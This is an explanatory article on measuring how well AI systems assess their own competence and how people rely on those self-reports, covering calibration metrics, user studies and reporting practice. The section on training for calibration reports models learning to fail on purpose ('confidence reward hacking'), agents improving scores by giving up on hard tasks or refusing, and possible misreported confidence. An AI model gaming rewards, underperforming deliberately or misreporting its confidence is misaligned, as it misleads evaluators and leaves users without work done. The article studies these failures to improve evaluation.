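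There is little evidence that the satisfaction scale works. Thirty-five people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judged whether each statement belonged in it. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 43 points and the bad ones 30, a difference that fell just short of significance at the 5% level. The bad explanations were deliberately sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements, so a fluent, detailed explanation that is wrong might still get a high rating.

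One statement on the scale is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. This statement is the closest to what an engineer needs, but her answer shows only whether she believes she can make that judgement. Her belief needs to be tested as much as the agent's estimate does.

### Testing the listener's picture of the system

Psychologists call a user's understanding of a system her mental model. Hoffman and colleagues list several ways to examine it, which an evaluator could adapt to a coding agent:

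- The engineer explains in her own words when the agent is likely to fail and why.
- She looks for planted mistakes in a description of the agent.
- She draws a diagram of how the agent works.
- She predicts the results of new tasks, gives her confidence in each prediction and explains it.

The evaluator can score her own explanation by breaking it into separate statements and comparing them with those in an expert's explanation. If the expert's explanation contains six statements and hers includes three of them, her completeness score is 50%. She should count false statements separately, because the completeness score doesn't penalize them.

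Asking the engineer for an explanation can also change her view of what she knows. Hoffman and colleagues note that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that having to explain one can correct this. They recommend using more than one test, because different tests can give different results. In one study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

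Counterfactual questions are especially useful for testing the reasons given in a self-report. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) cites a proposal that a good explanation must enable users to answer such questions. For example, after reading the qutebrowser report, the engineer could estimate how likely the agent would be to succeed if it had the Chromium name. To check her answer, the evaluator must give the agent the name and run it again.

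### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

When an engineer predicts whether an agent will succeed, the evaluator can score her probabilities with the same measures used for the agent's own probabilities. A control group should predict without seeing the self-report, since programmers can often recognize a hard task without it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this approach to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between the two in how well confidence matches accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As formulas:

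calibration gap = ECE of listeners' confidence − ECE of the model's confidence

discrimination gap = AUROC of the model's confidence − AUROC of listeners' confidence

(Yona and colleagues use the similar term "discriminative gap" for a model's own limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.)

In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and didn't show it to the participants. In a second experiment, described below, 179 other people saw explanations with varied wording. The table gives ECE followed by AUROC.

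| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.104, 0.751 | 0.154, 0.746 | 0.141, 0.781 |
| Participants', ordinary explanations | 0.264, 0.589 | 0.291, 0.602 | 0.165, 0.593 |
| Participants', wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150, 0.694 | 0.225, 0.652 | 0.111, 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the participants. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini.

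The choice of questions probably widened some of these gaps. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% to 63% and GPT-3.5's from 63% to 55%. Participants who knew roughly how often these models are usually right would therefore have looked overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about 50% with or without this selection.

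The discrimination gap may also be somewhat exaggerated. The paper's formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, and people who rate 40 answers probably repeat round numbers more often than a model repeats an exact token probability. If the researchers' software followed the formula, ties lowered the participants' scores.

A gap can be small even when listeners are poorly informed. If the model's confidence and the listeners' confidence both have an AUROC of 0.5, the discrimination gap is zero, although neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators should therefore report the listeners' scores as well as the gaps.

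### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain their answers as if they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Expressions of doubt lowered participants' confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it. But the extra text didn't help them recognize errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, and the statistical test favored no difference by about four to one. Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of doubt regardless of whether the model was unsure.

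To estimate the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording already matched it. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match if the model's confidence was at most 0.65, and "sure" if it was above 0.75. Among these responses, the discrimination gap shrank to between 0.06 and 0.09. The calibration gap also shrank, and for GPT-4o mini it became slightly negative, meaning participants were better calibrated than the model.

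The thresholds make the improvement look somewhat too large, because the researchers chose them to give good scores on the same responses. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, participants had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649 for GPT-3.5, still better than with ordinary explanations. The selection also means that nobody used a model with consistently matched wording. People who used one might learn to rely more on its hedges.

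Matched wording can improve expectations even when the reasons for doubt are poor. One question concerned a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both then have the same velocity. Because the prompt then told it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

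Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite 2024 work by Kim and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues as further evidence that people respond to expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues used a simulated trivia task without real model outputs. This kind of task can show how people interpret a phrase, but not whether a real model uses it appropriately.

### Appropriate reliance

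A decision to rely on a system can be wrong in two ways, because a person can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. A simple measure of appropriate reliance gives both equal weight:

appropriate reliance = ½ × (share of correct advice accepted + share of wrong advice rejected)

Someone who accepts everything scores 50%, as does someone who rejects everything. These two problems need different remedies, so reports should give the two shares alongside the average.

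The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues allow a rough calculation, because participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model's had been right in 39% of cases and theirs was right in 33%. The models were right about half the time overall, so for every 100 questions:

- The model was right on about 50, and participants accepted about 43 of those answers (86%).
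- The model was wrong on about 50, and participants rejected about 11 of those answers (22%).

That gives an appropriate reliance score of about 54%, barely better than accepting everything. Participants also got slightly fewer answers right than the model, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the replacement is right. Matched wording helped them recognize doubtful answers but didn't increase the number of questions they got right. The same warning would be more useful to an engineer who can write the fix herself.

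Agreement with a system isn't always reliance, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. To tell them apart, an evaluator can ask for the person's answer before showing the system's. The informative cases are those where only one of the two answers is correct. In these, the evaluator counts how often she switches to the system's answer when hers was wrong, and how often she keeps her own when the system's is wrong.

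### When trust rises and performance falls

Suppose an agent writes patches for 100 bugs, and 60 of the patches work. An engineer reviews each patch and either accepts it or writes her own, which works nine times out of ten. She does this once with the agent's brief self-reports and once, on a similar set of bugs, with long and polished ones. All the numbers are invented.

| | Brief reports | Long reports |
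|---|---|---|
| Her trust in the agent, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Working patches accepted | 50 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Faulty patches rejected | 30 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Appropriate reliance | 79% | 58% |
| Bugs fixed in the end | 86 | 67 |

With brief reports, she accepts 50 working patches and writes 40 of her own, of which 36 work. With long reports, she accepts 58 working patches but writes only 10 of her own, of which 9 work. Her trust has risen, but the total number of bugs fixed has fallen from 86 to 67.

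An evaluator who measured only trust would recommend the long reports. The number of bugs fixed is also an incomplete measure of performance, because it leaves out the 30 patches that the long reports save her from writing. Working alone, she would fix 90 bugs but have to write all 100 patches. Whether the agent is worth using therefore depends on how valuable her time is and how much harm an unfixed bug does.

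### Robots that say how they expect to perform

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested self-reports given before a task with 155 people online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move they made by hand, so driving 30 squares by hand lost them as many points as giving up.

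Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". For one group, the report was based on a version of the outcome score from Israelsen and colleagues' FaMSeC framework, calculated from 100 simulated runs. For the other group, the researchers picked the phrase at random. Every participant also did some tasks without a report.

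Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than without any. The researchers left random reports out of that comparison, so it doesn't establish that the reports' accuracy helped. Participants also gave up on more tasks when they had a report, so any report, accurate or not, may have made them more cautious. The effect was probably small. The paper gives its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the published test result implies about 0.15. The test also treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several.

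Self-reported trust rose only slightly with informed reports, and ratings of the robot's capability and reliability did not change significantly. Both ratings were much higher when the robot drove well. Most of the effect of the reports appeared in what participants did, so an evaluator who relied on the trust questionnaire would have missed it.

To measure that behavior, Conlon and colleagues used the control proportion:

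control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 15 moves and the participant makes 5, the control proportion is 0.5. Participants left more of the driving to the robot when it reported higher confidence, which suggests that they understood the phrases. But they also tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, so the control proportion measures how much people rely on the robot, not whether that reliance is appropriate. It also doesn't show where people took over, which matters because making five moves by hand could be right around a crater but waste points on open ground.

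These tasks were short, and Conlon and colleagues warn that a report made in advance can quickly go out of date in longer tasks. A robot that encounters unexpected debris would have to revise its report, and the evaluator would then have to check whether the operator noticed the change.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

If people rely on a robot badly after a self-report, the report may be flawed, or they may have misheard it, misunderstood it or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Norton and colleagues set out measures that help identify the cause.

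Some of their measures need no listener because they describe only the message's attributes, complexity and efficiency. Attributes include whether the robot gives a probability, refers to objects in the scene or suggests an alternative. Complexity includes the number of words, the amount of irrelevant detail, and comprehensiveness, which is the number of attributes in a message divided by the number the robot can communicate. If a robot can communicate eight attributes and a message includes four, its comprehensiveness is 0.5. A more comprehensive message isn't always better, because it takes longer to deliver, and delivery time is part of efficiency.

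Measures of human understanding fall into three groups, adapted from research on how pilots and other operators keep track of a situation:

| Group | What the person has to do | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Receive the message | Accuracy when repeating it back, share of the message received, time taken |
| Comprehension | Extract its meaning | Follow-up questions, ratings of clarity and quality, mental workload, time taken |
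| Projection | Use it to anticipate and plan | Accuracy of predictions, confidence in them, changes made to the robot's instructions or surroundings |

Suppose the gearbox robot says, "I am unlikely to succeed at retrieving the large screw." In a noisy workshop, the operator may hear only the first five words, which is a failure of perception. If she hears the whole sentence but thinks it refers to a different screw, that is a failure of comprehension. If she understands the sentence and turns the screw upright to help, she may have failed at projection, because the screw is too big for the gripper in any position.

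The groups are sequential, but a person can miss part of a message and still act correctly. An operator who hears only that the robot is unlikely to succeed may take over the whole task, including the large screw.

Two of the projection measures, clarity and congruity, can be high even when the operator's expectations are wrong. Projection clarity is how easily she can form an expectation, and congruity is how closely her expectations match the robot's. If her estimate of the chance of success and the robot's are both 90%, but the robot succeeds half the time, congruity is perfect and both estimates are 40 points too high. To test accuracy, an evaluator has to compare expectations with results. In one study that Norton and colleagues describe, researchers froze a simulation of several drones and asked the operators which way each would go next.

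Pausing a task to ask the operator questions gives precise answers but interrupts the work. Observing what she does is less disruptive, but the evaluator has to infer what she was thinking. If she moves a bin, she may have understood the robot's warning, or the bin may have been in her way.

### What satisfaction ratings can and cannot replace

Norton and colleagues classify ratings of goodness and satisfaction as measures of content quality, which they place under comprehension. Treating such ratings as a measure of understanding assumes that people can tell whether they have understood. The experiments on explanation length give reason to doubt this, since longer explanations made people surer of the answers without helping them spot errors. Steyvers and colleagues didn't ask about satisfaction, but they cite research showing that people generally prefer longer, more detailed explanations.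 They suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to produce overly convincing explanations. If so, a developer who optimizes a self-report for satisfaction could widen the gap between what the model's confidence indicates and what users believe.

A useful self-report can be unwelcome. If an agent completes only 20% of an engineer's tasks, a clear report should lower her trust in it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) says that explanations in general should raise trust and satisfaction only when the increase is justified. It also cites evidence that errors can reduce trust without affecting the team's overall performance.

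Ratings are still useful for finding out why a report isn't working. If engineers make poor predictions and say that the report lacks detail, the developer can try adding more. Low ratings can also be a sign that people will stop reading the reports, which a prediction test won't reveal if its participants are paid to read every one. The human ratings of CLUE's explanations of uncertainty, for example, are useful evidence of what people found helpful. If two versions of a report lead to equally accurate predictions and equally good decisions, the evaluator can reasonably choose the one that people prefer.

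## How good scores can mislead and what to report with them

Self-assessment scores become less trustworthy once a developer trains a system to improve them or uses them to choose between systems. A system can get a better score by becoming worse at its tasks. An evaluator can also accidentally raise the score by changing the tasks or leaving out some of the answers.

### When training changes the competence

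Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving and delegating, using labels based on what each model could solve before training. But the training could itself change which problems a model was able to solve. The researchers therefore gave every trained model five new attempts at each test problem and scored its decisions against the new results. They also measured how much of its problem-solving ability remained:

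capability ratio = accuracy after training / accuracy before training

The table gives the average ratio for six models, followed by the lowest and highest.

| Training method | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of decisions alone | 34% (2% to 89%) | 20% (1% to 49%) |
| Examples with the model's own analyses | 88% (50% to 99%) | 88% (76% to 93%) |
| Examples with a stronger model's analyses | 91% (72% to 106%) | 83% (61% to 95%) |
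| Reinforcement learning | 101% (99% to 102%) | 102% (100% to 107%) |

The first method's results vary widely by model and subject, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, two of the six models kept more than 80% of their accuracy and the other four kept less than 14%. One of the top two, Qwen3-14B, kept 84% in mathematics but only 7% in science, so an evaluator has to repeat the check for each model and subject.

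Learning from examples doesn't have to do this much damage. The two smallest Qwen models kept 95% to 100% of their accuracy in mathematics when training either changed only a small set of added weights or mixed ordinary problem-solving into the examples. Reinforcement learning still produced better decisions, with scores of about 0.85 compared with 0.62 to 0.75.

Without new attempts, the evaluator scores a model against abilities it no longer has. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 problems before training and can solve only 12 of those 60 afterwards. If it still chooses to solve exactly the original 60, all 100 decisions look right under the old labels, but 48 are wrong. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen3-4B on science questions. As they trained the model on decisions alone, its choices matched the old labels more closely while its ability declined.

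New labels can also produce misleading scores. If a model fails every task and always states 0 confidence that it will succeed, its predictions are perfectly accurate, so its overconfidence, ECE and Brier score are all zero, the best possible values. AUROC can't reveal the problem because it can't be computed without at least one success. The main score that Yang and colleagues used limits this problem by weighting the two choices equally, so a model that never solves anything gets about 0.5 at most.

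### When training rewards calibrated confidence

A model trained only for calibration can learn to fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics and on questions about supplied documents. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model solved 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics set. When they rewarded only a good Brier or logarithmic score, its accuracy was at most 0.03% at every difficulty level in every set. It learned to give replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the researchers call confidence reward hacking.

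The obvious remedy is to reward correct answers as well. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the stated confidence and k is the weight on calibration, the reward is:

reward = y − k(p − y)²

Suppose the model has a chance q of answering correctly and states that chance honestly. Its expected reward is q − kq(1 − q). If it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, its reward is exactly 0. An honest attempt therefore pays more only when:

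q > 1 − 1/k

With k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is q², so trying is always worthwhile and a better answer has a higher expected reward. With k = 2, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%.

Tan and colleagues tested k = 2, and their results varied widely by dataset. On the set with the 95% figure, accuracy hardly changed. On a harder mathematics set, it fell from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. On document questions, some of which lacked a passage needed for the answer, it fell from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones.

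The partial loss on the document questions is the most likely to go unnoticed, because giving up on hard tasks can improve every self-assessment score. In an invented example, two agents are given 100 tasks, half easy, with an 80% chance of success, and half hard, with a 30% chance. One agent tries every task and states those chances. The other does the same on the easy tasks but gives up on the hard ones and states a 0% chance of success.

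| | Tries everything | Gives up on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 55 | 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Anyone who compared the agents on self-assessment alone would choose the one that completes 15 fewer tasks.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the reward with k = 1 and proved that it favors both accuracy and calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents, then tested it on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

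| Model | HotpotQA | Six new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40%, 0.53 | 53%, 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63%, 0.37 | 54%, 0.46 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 62%, 0.03 | 56%, 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and its benefit carried over to new subjects, where ordinary training made calibration worse. But the ECE on new subjects was still 0.21, seven times the figure on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error in new domains is often high. They also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so their probabilities added up to more than 1.

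Even the 0.03 on HotpotQA looks better than it is. The model's Brier score there was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer. The model improved mostly by learning its overall success rate, and much less by learning which answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, one version of the model was first given 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the best calibration on new subjects, with an ECE of 0.18 compared with 0.25 for the version without the examples. It also had the lowest accuracy, 44% compared with 51%, so a developer choosing by ECE would have picked the least accurate version.

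A proof about a reward applies to the best model that the reward could produce, which training may not reach. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe still reduced accuracy on the easy problems in the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' calibration reward. The model averaged 54% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64% after ordinary training. On factual questions, its ECE rose from 0.105 to 0.354.

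Ni and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used their own version of the training, so the 10-point loss may not be typical. Their method trains a probe, a separate network that leaves the main model's competence intact. One version had an ECE of about 0.10 on both the mathematics and the factual questions. But the probe produces the confidence score, and the main model's own stated confidence doesn't improve.

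### When the mix of tasks changes

Calibration can also change while the system stays exactly the same. Suppose an agent states 80% on easy tasks and completes 90% of them, and states 60% on hard tasks and completes 30%. It is 10 points underconfident on the easy tasks and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones. If h is the share of hard tasks in a test:

overconfidence = −0.10 × (1 − h) + 0.30 × h = 0.40h − 0.10

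| Share of hard tasks | Mean confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 78% | −2 points | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 64% | 42% | 22 points | 0.26 | 0.70 |

A developer who tested this agent mostly on easy tasks could truthfully report almost no overconfidence, while an engineer who gave it mostly hard ones would find it 22 points overconfident. AUROC, which measures ranking, also changes with the mix of tasks, so using it instead doesn't avoid the problem.

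Reporting results for each difficulty level lets the engineer calculate the agent's overconfidence on her own mix of tasks. If 60% of her tasks are hard, she should expect overconfidence of 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.10, or 14 percentage points. This assumes that her hard tasks resemble the hard tasks in the test. An agent that is calibrated at each level separately stays calibrated on any mix of the two levels, which is a much stronger property than good calibration on one test.

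Averaging results differently can have the same effect as changing the tasks. Ni and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, after ordinary training, to state its confidence on the five mathematics benchmarks. Its average confidence was above 95% on each, but its ECE ranged from 0.059 on the 500 problems of MATH500 to 0.646 on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition. The average ECE is 0.34 if each benchmark counts equally, as in the paper, and 0.13 if each problem does. Both averages are correct, but each on its own would give a reader a very different view of the model.

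### When answers are missing

The ECE of 0.059 on MATH500 is also smaller than the gap between the model's average confidence (99.7%) and its accuracy (85.2%), which is 0.145. That can't happen if the ECE and the gap cover the same answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but not in ECE.

Ni and colleagues calculated accuracy from all responses, but ECE only from those with a valid confidence score. For ECE to be as low as 0.059, at least 93.8% of the scored answers must have been right. So at least 9% of the responses had no usable score, and these were wrong more often than the rest. Some may have reached the length limit before the model stated its confidence. The omission doesn't weaken the case for the separate network, because it makes a competing method look better. Readers can quickly check any published result by comparing ECE with the gap between average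 confidence and accuracy.

Missing answers matter even more when the engineer needs a finished task. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks. It states 80% confidence on 80 of them and completes 64 of those. It refuses eight others and runs out of time on the remaining 12 without stating a confidence. If the evaluator drops those 20 tasks, the agent has a success rate of 80% and an ECE of zero, even though the engineer gets only 64 of the 100 tasks completed.

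If refusals count as predictions of failure, an agent could improve its Brier score by refusing more, because each refusal adds a task with a confidence of 0 and an outcome of 0. It is better to have the agent attempt the refused tasks in a separate run. If it completes six of the eight, it was wrong to refuse most of them. For the 12 unfinished tasks, the evaluator can calculate the score twice, assuming the agent stated a confidence of 0 on all of them and then a confidence of 1. Together with the 80 rated tasks, that gives a Brier score between 0.14 and 0.27, compared with 0.16 when the unfinished tasks are left out.

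Dropping unusable answers can also leave a set of tasks that is easier than the original, if models fail to give usable answers mainly on hard tasks. This may have happened with the admission-test puzzles that Michael and colleagues used.

Tests that require a system to attempt a task, like other tests of self-assessment, depend on sincere effort. A system with an incentive to fail on purpose or misreport its confidence could make the results misleading.

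### What developers publish

Developers' documents rarely contain the figures needed for any of these checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model releases, including DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. They describe their review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. It doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether reporting has changed since.

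Most of the benchmarks in these documents already judge whether each answer is correct, so a developer could measure calibration by recording a confidence score as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the missing calibration figures to convention. They want every benchmark result and major leaderboard to include a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings.

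Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main score so that a confident wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". Most benchmarks currently give both zero, which rewards guessing.

A calibration column on a leaderboard would be useful only next to the success rate. Ranking models by expected calibration error (ECE) alone would put a model that fails every task and always predicts failure at the top.

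### What to report

An evaluation of self-assessment should report the following, with each item included because of a failure that its absence can hide:

- The success rate and the number of tasks. A model can get a perfect ECE and Brier score by failing everything and predicting failure.
- The success rate before and after any training for self-assessment. Some models lost nearly all of their problem-solving ability.
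- The rule for success and the results of any audit of the answer key. Tests that reject correct solutions make an accurate agent look overconfident.
- When the system gave its estimate, what it could see, and the exact wording of the question. Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 points.
- A reliability diagram with counts, the Brier score and AUROC. An agent that always states 0.4 can have an ECE of zero without separating any tasks.
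- Intervals, and the ECE that chance alone would produce. In a small test, even a perfectly calibrated agent can appear miscalibrated.
- Results for each difficulty level or source, and the share of tasks in each. The same agent can look calibrated on one mix and 22 points overconfident on another.
- The number of refusals, unfinished tasks and unusable answers, and how the evaluator scored them. Leaving them out can turn 64 successes in 100 into a success rate of 80%.
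- Results on tasks unlike those used for training or recalibration. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on new ones.
- For hedged wording, how well the model's intrinsic confidence predicts correct answers. A model that repeats the same wrong answer without hedging gets a perfect faithfulness score.
- For stated reasons, the effect of changing the named factor on both the estimate and the success rate. A factor can raise one and leave the other where it was.
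- For reports that people will use, their predictions and decisions with and without the report. A report can make people more confident without helping them spot errors.
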